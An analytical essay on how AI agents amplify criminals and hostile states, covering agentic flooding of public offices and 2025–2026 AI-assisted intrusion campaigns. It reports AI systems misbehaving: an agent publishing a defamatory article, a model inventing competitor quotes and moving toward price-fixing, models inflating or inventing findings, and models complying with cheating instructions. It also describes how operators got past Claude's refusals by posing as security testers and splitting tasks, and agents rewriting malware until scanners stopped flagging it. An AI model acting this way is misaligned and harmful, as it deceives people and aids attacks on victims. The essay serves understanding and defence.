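# How AI agents extend the reach of malicious actors, and how institutions can withstand automated pressure

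## AI agents, misuse, and the channels institutions keep open

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that has tools such as a web browser or an email account and some freedom to plan and carry out tasks with many steps. People use agents to write software, sort invoices and deal with public offices. Criminals and hostile states use them too. Because an agent does work that once required hired help, one malicious person can attempt more than before. Some of what these agents produce goes to courts, regulators, councils, parliaments and records offices, which accept letters, forms and filings from strangers.

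The subject raises three questions. The first is how far agents extend the reach of malicious actors. The second is whether serious harm is more likely to come first from those actors or from AI systems acting in ways nobody asked for. The third is what a defence would involve, particularly for an office that has to keep answering its post. The answers depend a good deal on how one distinguishes a chatbot from an agent, and harm done by a person from harm done by a machine.

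### From chatbot to agent

Suppose a resident wants a parking permit. A chatbot will explain the rules and perhaps draft a covering letter, but the resident still has to find the right page, type in the details, find a proof of address and remember to chase the council three weeks later. An agent does the whole task. It makes a plan, finds the form on the council's website, reads the conditions, fills in the fields, attaches a utility bill from the resident's files and submits the application. If the website returns an error because the bill is too old, the agent looks for a newer one and tries again. It then saves the reference number in a notes file and checks the inbox each morning until the council replies. If the council has a query, the agent drafts an answer.

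The model itself only produces text. The code, tools and memory files around it, called scaffolding, let it chain steps together. When the model outputs a request to open a web page, the scaffolding opens the page and adds its contents to the text the model works from next. The model then produces another request, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or the program reaches a preset limit. Memory files are needed because a model can work with only so much text at once, and dealings with councils take weeks.

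*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes current agents in much these terms, but also shows how loosely the word has been used. It compares seven definitions from computer science, starting with a 1995 textbook that counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent, which would include a thermostat. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needed a test for actual products. It required that a system be able to make at least three tool calls unaided, work from a goal without step-by-step instructions, and change things on a computer as well as read them. Thirty widely used products met this test and the index's other conditions, and twelve of them were chat applications with tools attached. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) goes further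 and counts ordinary consumer chatbots as agents, since most can now search the web. Whether a system is an agent is therefore a matter of degree, and one way to measure this is by what the person still has to do. For example, a resident might approve the agent's work by reading a form before it is submitted, or only observe it, first hearing of the application when the permit arrives.

Staufer and colleagues use words like "plan" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without attributing intentions to the system, and that is a sensible way to read these words.

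The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which uses evidence up to December 2025, states that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Agents also cause harm differently from chatbots. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually does damage when somebody acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code that it wrote. An agent can run the code itself, which removes a person who might have reconsidered.

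### Who meant the harm

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause, whether or not the AI's developer approves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a narrower definition, in which the user must also be acting against the developer's intent. That suits a company deciding how to police its own product, but it is too narrow for an intelligence service that trains its own model, because the developer may be the culprit. It also fits badly with open-weight models, whose public parameters let anyone run them outside the developer's control, so the developer's intent may matter little.

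Autonomous AI harm is harm that results from an AI system's own choices and that no person intended or ordered. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, using "knowingly" in a very loose sense that doesn't require a guilty mind. They call it a mistake when the system lacks the relevant knowledge, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. They think testing and other ordinary safety engineering deal with mistakes fairly well, and they expect severe harm to be much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. Most of the argument about serious autonomous harm is therefore about misalignment.

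Harm can also occur when no one intends it and every agent works properly. If ten thousand residents each have an agent file a sincere objection to the same building project, the volume may bring the planning office to a halt. Shah and colleagues call this kind of harm structural.

Vague orders are an awkward case, because a person can tell an agent to raise profits or get a proposal accepted, and the agent may choose harmful means that the person never named and might or might not have welcomed. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how readily people take advantage of such vagueness. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported them for money, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so anyone could earn more by lying. Among people who reported for themselves, 95% were honest.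 Others had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, and about 75% of them asked for honest reports. A third group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% of them chose full accuracy. In a second study, people could decide whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it morally easier to want cheating than to ask for it explicitly.

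The 15% figure calls for some caution, because the stakes were only cents and labelling one end of the dial "profit" somewhat encouraged cheating. When other participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, which is how people direct agents today, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked more of it from machines than from human helpers. But about half of the human helpers refused an instruction to cheat outright, although they would have earned money by following it, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. Those models belong to the GPT-4 generation and are a poor guide to current ones, but the finding about people is less dated.

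Newer models can still use bad methods to pursue an ordinary commercial goal. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers Andon Labs's test of a 2026 Anthropic model, which ran a simulated business with profit as its target. The model made up competitors' quotes when haggling with suppliers. At one point it wrote that price-fixing could break American antitrust law, but it later moved towards a similar arrangement.

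Unlike that simulation, a case from early 2026 had a real victim. After Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent published a defamatory article about him. The Decoder reported that the agent's operator then came forward anonymously and said he had neither commissioned the article nor read it before it was published. He said he had only wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without human help. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh treats the incident as misaligned behaviour in real-world use. He may well be right, but that conclusion relies heavily on the word of an anonymous operator with an obvious interest in it.

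A workable rule is to sort such cases by what the operator wanted. If he wanted Shambaugh hurt and left the details to the agent, that is indirect misuse. If he only wanted code accepted and would have stopped the article had he seen it, the harm counts as autonomous, though he was also careless. Someone who keeps instructions vague to avoid knowing what the agent will do falls in between, and the die-roll results give some reason to think such people are not rare.

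### How much difference the AI makes

The important measure of AI misuse is uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. A fraudster who uses AI only to correct his spelling, for example, is not much more dangerous than before. The division into speed, scale and depth comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's account of malicious operations it found and stopped on its own models.

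A lobbyist who fakes letters from the public to members of a parliament is astroturfing, so called because it imitates a grass-roots campaign. In this example, speed is how soon the letters are ready, say an afternoon instead of a month. Scale is how many letters go out, and to how many members. Depth is how much goes into each letter, from a slogan with a name under it to two pages that cite the member's voting record and the waiting times at the local hospital. The three need not rise together, since mail-merge software gave lobbyists scale decades ago with hardly any depth.

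Uplift is how much more someone can do with an AI model than without it. Researchers can measure it with an uplift study, which Bengio and colleagues define as comparing people who work on a task with an AI model to a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. A real attack has no control group, so Anthropic can see what an attacker did with its model but has to estimate what the same attacker would have managed without it. That estimate depends on what else was available, because someone who loses access to one model may do nearly as well with another.

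### Why the door is open

Unlike companies, public institutions mostly cannot take down their contact pages when they no longer want the mail, because their work depends on being open to the public. A court must hear whoever has a claim, and if it picked its litigants it would be of little use to anyone without connections to the judges. Regulators learn about dishonest traders largely from strangers' complaints. Councils consult residents before they settle a local plan, and members of parliament need to hear from people who did not vote for them. A records office that released documents only to people it already trusted would defeat the purpose of releasing them.

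The law often requires this openness. Schmitz and colleagues list response requirements and rights to an explanation among the obligations that limit what an office can do when demand surges, and they note that charging a fee for a welfare application is illegal in many jurisdictions. A single submission can therefore oblige an official to work on it, whatever its merit. The official also can't easily tell whether a person or an AI sent it, since most of the thirty products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not, by default, disclose to third parties that they are AI.

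### The limit nobody designed

Institutions could manage the volume of writing they received largely because writing takes effort. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* opens with the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which stopped taking new stories in 2023 because so many submissions were AI-generated. Its editors had never needed a rule against sending hundreds of stories, since stories take weeks to write. The essay also discusses courts, lawmakers and newspapers, which had relied on the same difficulty without having to think about it.

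In a simple economic model, a person submits a request when the expected benefit *b* is greater than the cost *c*, which includes time and aggravation as well as any fee. The number of requests is then the number of people for whom *b* > *c*. If the cost falls to *c′*, the office also hears from everyone whose *b* lies between *c′* and *c*, people who had a reason to write before but didn't think it worth the trouble. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that individuals do not calculate so neatly, but the model often describes whole populations well. They cite a case that did not involve language models, in which reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

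Agents lower *c* in several ways. Schmitz and colleagues divide the burdens of dealing with government into learning the rules, complying with them, and the psychological toll of repeated contact. The agent with the parking permit reduces all three, because it reads the conditions, does the paperwork and waits for the reply. They use the term agentic flooding for cases where the resulting surge puts a service under substantial strain. They conclude that the services in the more serious cases had owed their resilience to "friction rather than design". Those services had few limits on the length or number of submissions, and the difficulty of the procedure had determined who got as far as submitting.

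Some governments know that tiresome procedures reduce claims and tolerate them, and a few keep the procedures tiresome on purpose. Schmitz and colleagues note that the British Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on historical take-up. Public budgets therefore now depend on the effort of claiming, though that effort may have begun as an accident.

The effort of writing a letter or filing a claim was never a fair filter. It held back people who write badly or cannot afford a lawyer, but it did not stop vexatious litigants, who file one meritless claim after another and are entitled to file each of them. The rich have always been able to hire someone to put their case, and Schneier on Security welcomes AI that gives everybody else the same help. But besides holding down the numbers, effort made each letter weak evidence that a real person had cared enough to write it.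 An agent removes that effort both for a resident with a genuine grievance and for a lobbyist inventing a thousand grievances.

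## How agents let one person run a large operation

The effort required also limited criminals. To rob a company through its computers, they had to find a way in, write or adapt the tools, pick the valuable files out of thousands and negotiate with the victim. Few people can do all of this well, and those who can have limited time, so the larger operations had something like a staff. Agents now do much of that work. The evidence on malicious agents is also best for computer crime, because an intrusion can leave records with both the victim and the company whose model the attacker used.

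### Who does what

A person picks a goal and one or more targets and describes them to a lead agent. The lead agent splits the goal into smaller jobs for sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model, each with its own instructions. One sub-agent might list a target's websites while another reads the target's published code for mistakes. The sub-agents work at the same time, and each sends back a short report. The lead agent sees only these reports, so the raw material does not use up the limited amount of text it can process at once.

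Sub-agents make mistakes, so operators add a check to keep the lead agent from sending others after false leads. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking extortionist whose system retested each finding to see whether it gave access, added the ones that worked to a running report and went on to the next target. The agents also save what they find. A group of Chinese-speaking operators kept files of targets, stolen passwords and standing instructions that carried over between sessions, so nobody had to brief the agents again each time.

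After each round, the person comes back, reads the summary, drops targets that look hopeless and chooses new ones. The person also decides whether to sell the stolen data, publish it or hold it for ransom.

An operator's instructions can be very loose. In many of the thefts that Anthropic investigated, the operator gave the agent a general aim, such as taking whatever data a stolen password would open. The agent then explored the network, wrote and ran its own programs, and kept going until it had finished. Very often the operator may not have understood the network they were robbing, although learning an unfamiliar network used to be a large part of the skill needed for such thefts.

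People have kept the decisions that matter most to them: whom to attack, whether the results are any good, and how to turn them into money. This is probably because an agent cannot easily identify the victims its operator is afraid to anger, and a buyer of stolen data wants to deal with someone he has dealt with before. How much else people do varies a lot. Some operators used the model as an engineering assistant and did the break-in themselves. Others let it run commands inside a victim's network but chose each target by hand, and a few left groups of agents to work on several victims for hours or days with hardly any supervision. Anthropic also found jobs that ran on a timer with nobody watching, though these were chores such as renewing stolen access.

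Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a human directed every step. Leaving agents unsupervised lets an operator attack more targets, faster and for less money, but the harm from any one break-in depends more on what the victim had stored than on how closely a human supervised the agents.

### The attacker's arithmetic

For somebody who is after money, a target is worth attacking when

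*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, *V* is what a success pays and *c* is what the attempt costs. Take a small firm from which a thief could get $2,000, and suppose that one attempt in a hundred works. The expected gain is 0.01 × $2,000, or $20. If a skilled person has to spend an afternoon on the attempt, at a cost of $200, the thief loses $180 on average and will leave the firm alone. If agents can make the same attempt for $5, he gains $15 on average. The firm itself is no richer and no more careless than it was before.

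A single attempt at these odds nearly always fails, so the thief can count on a profit only across many attempts. If he targets a thousand such firms, he can expect ten successes, worth $20,000 in total. Skilled labour would cost him $200,000, while agents would cost $5,000 and leave a profit of $15,000.

Dividing both sides by *p* gives *V* > *c*/*p*, so *c*/*p* is the threshold above which a payoff is worth pursuing. At $200 an attempt the threshold is $20,000, and at $5 it is $500. The lower cost therefore brings in every target worth between $500 and $20,000. These are the poorer targets, since those worth more than $20,000 were already profitable. Anthropic likewise argues that agents make marginal targets viable by cutting costs while leaving the possible payoffs largely unchanged.

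The work that people still do sets a minimum on how much a victim must have to be worth robbing. Suppose that turning a successful break-in into money takes $300 worth of the thief's own time. He spends that time only when he succeeds, so the condition becomes *p*(*V* − 300) > *c*, and the threshold at $5 an attempt rises from $500 to $800. Even if the agents cost nothing, nobody with less than $300 to lose would be worth robbing. That minimum would fall if agents also took over the haggling.

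The formula also shows what a defender can do. If better passwords and faster software updates cut the chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, the expected gain from the small firm falls from $20 to $2, and even a $5 attack loses money on average. The formula leaves out the risk of arrest. Agents do not obviously reduce that risk, and someone who attacks a thousand firms gives each of them a reason to call the police.

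Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, reaches a similar conclusion from experience. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports his argument that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only uniform automated scanning. Agents make it practical to search an obscure organisation's forgotten web addresses and in-house software too. Roth thinks small organisations no longer get some protection from being obscure or having an unusual set-up, as they once did.

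### What 832 banned accounts can show

The largest body of evidence on what malicious users have asked of a model comes from accounts that Anthropic shut down. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues selected only the banned accounts with enough detail on record to match what the user did against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They counted 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques.

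Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the harm that followed or could have followed. Security specialists usually multiply such factors, because an attack fails if it lacks a necessary element, but this score adds them. Suppose a novice experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a dangerous program, and the case scores 0 for intent, 30 for the model's help and 30 for possible harm. Multiplying these would give 0, so defenders would overlook the case, whereas adding them gives 60. The drawback of adding is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will work, only how worried a defender should be about the case.

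Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Most accounts still used the model for preparation, and 560 of the 832 used it to help write malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from the first computer an intruder controls to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement distinguished the riskiest users better than any other technique. Over the year, requests for help with phishing and building tools became less common, while requests useful only to someone already inside a network became more common.

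Guru and colleagues found that technical skill correlated surprisingly weakly with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), so differences in skill go with only about 8% of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques a person used was no better a guide. A state-sponsored espionage group that the company stopped in 2025 had the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffolding, which let the model carry out the stages of an attack in sequence by itself.

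This figure is not enough to show that skill has stopped mattering. The score includes the model's contribution, so an expert who needs little help will score low on that part however much damage he does. The sample also includes only people who had done enough to get banned and leave a detailed record, so the most skilled users may be missing because they avoided getting caught. Leaving out people at one end of the range tends to shrink correlations.

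Another finding casts some doubt on the idea that agents make the difference. Four-fifths of the users worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but people who used only the chat window had about the same risk scores. Part of the explanation may be that asking a coding agent for a script is not very different from asking a chatbot. Few people had built anything like the espionage group's scaffolding.

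The rise from 33% to 56% also needs careful interpretation. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain some of it, although they also saw more users asking for help inside live networks. Because the figure is a share, it could also rise if harmless dabblers left for another company's model, even if the number of dangerous users stayed the same. A sample of people caught misusing one company's products cannot show how many attackers there are, what undetected attackers were doing, or what any of them would have managed without the model.

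The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) says the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, since they can avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other models. It gives no figures, but later FBI findings offer some support. The FBI examined copies of one popular attack program in criminal hands and found Chinese models in use more often than American ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common. The data could easily overstate what ordinary users do, because accounts with too little detail to classify probably belonged mostly to people who tried something once and gave up. The 6.5% figure may also be out of date, because the sample ends in March 2026,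 when some of the operations that Anthropic described in September were only starting.

### A lone activist and a loose gang

The September cases are at the extreme end of the range. Anthropic acknowledges that they are not typical, because it picked the most notable and novel operations it had found.

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used the AI model Claude against European political parties, think-tanks, media and the firms that supply their software. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from paying customers, who were billed for the computing. Sub-agents surveyed the targets, read code for weaknesses and checked findings from different AI models. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14, or a third. That rate is far higher than the 1% in the worked example, but the activist had presumably already dropped unpromising targets from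 the list.

The agents took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that parties use to manage campaigns. Elsewhere the activist got lists of party members and donors, a mailbox with 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors. The activist also tampered with one victim's backups, so that restoring the old system would have let the activist back in.

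The activist's later use of the data is perhaps the clearest example of uplift in the case. They built a search engine that combined the data they had stolen with tens of millions of rows from other people's earlier breaches, including national health identifiers. They put it on the dark web, where visitors could search for a name and see whether that person had ties to the political movement the activist opposed. Nearly all of this was ordinary software engineering, such as matching records, cleaning up phone numbers and ranking results. But joining stolen files by name makes them easy to use against a particular person, which is hard to do while they are separate. Because the activist's motive was political, *V* was not a sum of money here, and there is no way to know what it was worth to them.

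Anthropic believes that one person created the whole platform, and that campaigns of this size would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The first claim is fairly strong because the company could watch the work on its own model, but the second can only be an estimate.

In the other case, the motive was money. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several groups of users it suspects of being affiliates, which had separate tools but worked in much the same way. One suspected affiliate, also a French speaker, used ten rented machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside by mistake. An ordinary program can do much of this searching, and criminals were scanning the internet in bulk long before they had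 language models. Agents help mostly after the scan, by working out what a key opens and what to do there.

Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took the data of about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens across over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In a separate break-in, the intruders used one developer's stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

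These thefts complicate the claim that payoffs stay the same. A given victim may be no more willing to pay than before, but a thief who breaks into a supplier with 200 customers has to sort through each customer's data before he can threaten them. A small gang working by hand might have got through a dozen before the supplier noticed. Labour always limited part of *V*, and agents raise that part too. One of the attackers also claimed to have collected smaller sums, $2,000 and $5,000, from two victims' schemes for rewarding people who report security flaws, while extorting the same companies.

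Using agents did not make the operator with the ten machines discreet. He left his own server's address and several passwords exposed. He also registered a web address that imitated the French national police, apparently to brand his shop selling stolen payment cards.

### The autumn of 2026

All of this comes from one company describing users of its own product. Governments have also reported findings from the victims' side, and much of what they found involves ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model of the user's choice to a set of hacking tools. Its developer released it in the summer of 2026 for security teams to test their own networks, and withdrew it in October after criminals started using it, but copies still circulate.

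The FBI's notice of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), states that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. Some intrusions went from picking a target to privileged access in under three hours, though International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) adds that this was the fastest case, not the average. Police in South Korea arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The gang had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

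On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a statement by three of its staff (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the centre had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The centre described the new programs as quick, exhaustive and cheap to run in large numbers. It did not quantify the rise.

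In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) (roughly, "recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"), Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counted the reports of such leaks that companies sent it. The monthly total rose gradually from 166 in April to 303 in September, or about 10 a day. In the first sixteen days of October there were 830, or about 52 a day.

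The regulator's table does not mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of the attacks to AI tools, which fits the timing, but people working without AI could have produced the same count. The table also counts reports rather than attacks, so when a contractor loses a client's data, both may report the same event. ASCII's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！* (2026) ("too many data leaks this year!"), a list of disclosures by Japanese listed companies, shows how much this can inflate a total. Of 85 disclosures in the first full week of November, 56 came through a single mail-delivery service. If those 56 are counted as one attack, the week's total drops to 30.

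Some incidents were already being reported more than once in April, so double reporting can explain the jump only to the extent that break-ins at shared suppliers became more common. ASCII's list suggests that they did. Part of the fivefold increase is therefore probably one intrusion reported many times, though this makes little difference to the people whose data leaked. The regulator's table also undercounts incidents, because it leaves out government bodies and most reports from finance and telecoms.

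On 5 December the FBI issued another warning, saying that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau did not name the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted. It described a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). A few days earlier the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American civilian networks, had said it was responding to numerous such incidents in federal, state and local government.

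Three governments thus report the same change within a few weeks, without relying on Anthropic's records. None has published a count of attacks sorted by whether an agent carried them out, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce a reliable one. Investigators were also looking for AI by then, and ARTEX and similar programs are easier to spot than a patient human because they create a lot of conspicuous network activity. The monitoring firm Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services running such programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, though some presumably belong to the security testers for whom the programs were written. Even so, investigators' expectation of finding AI is unlikely to explain a fivefold jump in the daily number of Japanese companies disclosing a breach. A real rise, of uncertain size, is by far the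 most likely explanation.

### Old methods, repeated cheaply

Most of the case for a more sceptical reading of the same events comes from the British centre. The attackers used no new weaknesses, the programs gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before, and good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything the centre had seen. Infosecurity Magazine lists default passwords, leaked passwords and misconfigured systems as the usual ways in. The Korean financial institutions in the FBI's notice had not required a second proof of identity at login. On this view, the events of autumn 2026 were the result of neglected security, and AI is a convenient thing to blame.

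The earlier record supports this. In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that up to 2027 AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new kinds of attack. In the year to August 2026, before the rise, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Anthropic also says that none of its cases depended on a wholly new technique. The French-speaking activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software, but it was a familiar type of flaw.

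The sceptics are right about the methods, and their point usefully corrects claims that machines can break into anything. But it doesn't show that little has changed. Many organisations had weak security for years and came to no harm, because nobody with the skill to exploit it thought them worth the time. Richard Horne, the centre's chief executive, makes much the same point in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, saying that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that used to be unimaginable. In the formula, a badly run clinic or a small council always had a high *p*, but a high *c* protected it.

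"Preventable" also describes a single attack on an organisation that has done everything it should. Across a whole country, the number of break-ins is roughly the number of attempts times *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If better security cuts *p* to a tenth while cheap agents multiply the attempts by ten, the number of break-ins stays the same. Better security can also make attempts unprofitable, as it did for the small firm when the expected gain fell to $2 against a cost of $5. But if the cost of an attempt falls to $1, the firm is worth attacking again, even though its passwords are just as good.

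Sceptics have a harder time dismissing the speed of these attacks. An organisation with sensible alarms can still lose its data if the theft is over before anyone with authority has read them. Roth says in Help Net Security that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a working system offline can take an hour. For now, the noise these programs make helps defenders somewhat. The British centre thinks this may not last if the developers of later programs care more about stealth. Martin reports that the centre's technology chief, David Chismon, thinks AI will favour attackers over defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

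## What hostile states gain

AI agents let an intelligence service pursue more targets with the staff it already has. This differs from what thieves gain, since cheap agents let them profit from victims who were once not worth the trouble, while an intelligence service doesn't need its targets to pay. For example, a service with forty trained hackers and a list of a thousand ministries, embassies and arms manufacturers would have to leave most of the list alone. With agents, the same forty people could cover more of it in less time. Agents also save governments labour on surveillance by doing the programming and reading. And because one or two people with agents can now do the work of a small firm, a government has more outsiders to choose from when it wants to be able to deny involvement in an operation.

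### Thirty targets and a few approvals

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign running on Claude Code. It spent ten days tracing and banning the accounts, and in November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called "suspected" in its 2026 report. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

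A human operator started each attack by entering a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found, and an operator used this to decide whether to go ahead with the break-in. Operators also approved the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network and made the final choice of what to take. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got round this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

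Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but how autonomous that makes the campaign depends on what one counts. In one of the two examples Anthropic gives timings for, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, the model took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore about 3 to 5%, even less than the estimate implies. The model's share of the decisions was much smaller than its share of the time, because a person picked every target and approved the steps with the most serious consequences. Anthropic calls the attack "largely executed without human intervention" and also describes those approvals in detail. Both descriptions are defensible, but someone who hears only the percentage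 might think that no person was directing the attack.

Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account because the company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that would help other investigators look for the same group. It inferred the model's share of the work from the number and speed of requests to its own service. Some specialists still avoid calling such attacks autonomous. Levi Gundert of the security company Recorded Future said in February 2026 that AI was helping states and criminals by scaling up deception, "not through autonomous attacks", according to Computer Weekly's *Western cyber alliances risk fragmenting in new world order* (2026). After a much larger wave of attacks that October, Google analyst Rohit Nambiar saw no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI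 hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. Somebody therefore had to check its results, which used up part of the labour it saved. If a check takes ten minutes and one finding in five is real, a skilled person spends an average of fifty minutes checking for each real finding. Agents can do some of the checking, such as trying a password, but it is harder to test automatically whether a stolen memo matters to Chinese foreign policy.

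By October 2026 such errors were not holding these groups back much. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX, the free attack program, against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries in four regions of the world among the targets, along with American defence companies and telecoms providers. The program ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, and an operator gave it instructions in Chinese at decision points.

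It is unclear how many of those attacks worked. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations, but told journalists that about 140, or 70% of the total, had definitely or probably suffered a break-in, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The increase in pace is clearer. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on such groups, said that a hacker at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Agents try many things that fail, so the group is not 37 times as productive. But when one route failed, the agents moved on to another without waiting for a person. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that a single operator can probably now apply more techniques to more targets at once than would be feasible by hand.

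In a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the security company Kaspersky found that the intruders broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They seem to speak Chinese, but Kaspersky has not tied them to any known group. After they installed an AI agent, they controlled the main administrators' accounts within three to four days. The steps that Help Net Security gives times for account for only about six hours of those three to four days.

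### Rebuilding whatever defenders catch

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a group that had automated the upkeep of its tools as well as its attacks. One of the group's operators spoke Russian, and Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

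The group's agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents altered the program, rebuilt it and checked again until nothing flagged it, then deployed the new version. Other automated routines registered web addresses, sent deceptive emails and watched for people who fell for them. The human operator mostly stepped in to improve the standing instructions.

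The group copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components. It also stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the design, the suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. It took email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It broke into at least three hotel wi-fi providers to reach travellers, and used guest records to pick out those connected with Ukraine.

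The rebuilding matters because of how security companies usually deal with malware. When a company finds a malicious program on one customer's computer, it writes a signature, a description that lets software recognise the program, and sends it to all its customers. The program is then useless against any of them, and the attackers have to make another. Suppose defenders spend $2,000 to find and describe a program, and attackers spend $20,000 on programmers' wages to replace it. Each round costs the attackers ten times as much as the defenders, so the attackers have a good reason to use their tools sparingly. If agents can make the replacement for $50, the defenders pay forty times as much as the attackers.

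Time matters as well. If a program goes unnoticed for *u* days and takes *r* days to replace, the attackers have a working tool for a fraction

*u*/(*u* + *r*)

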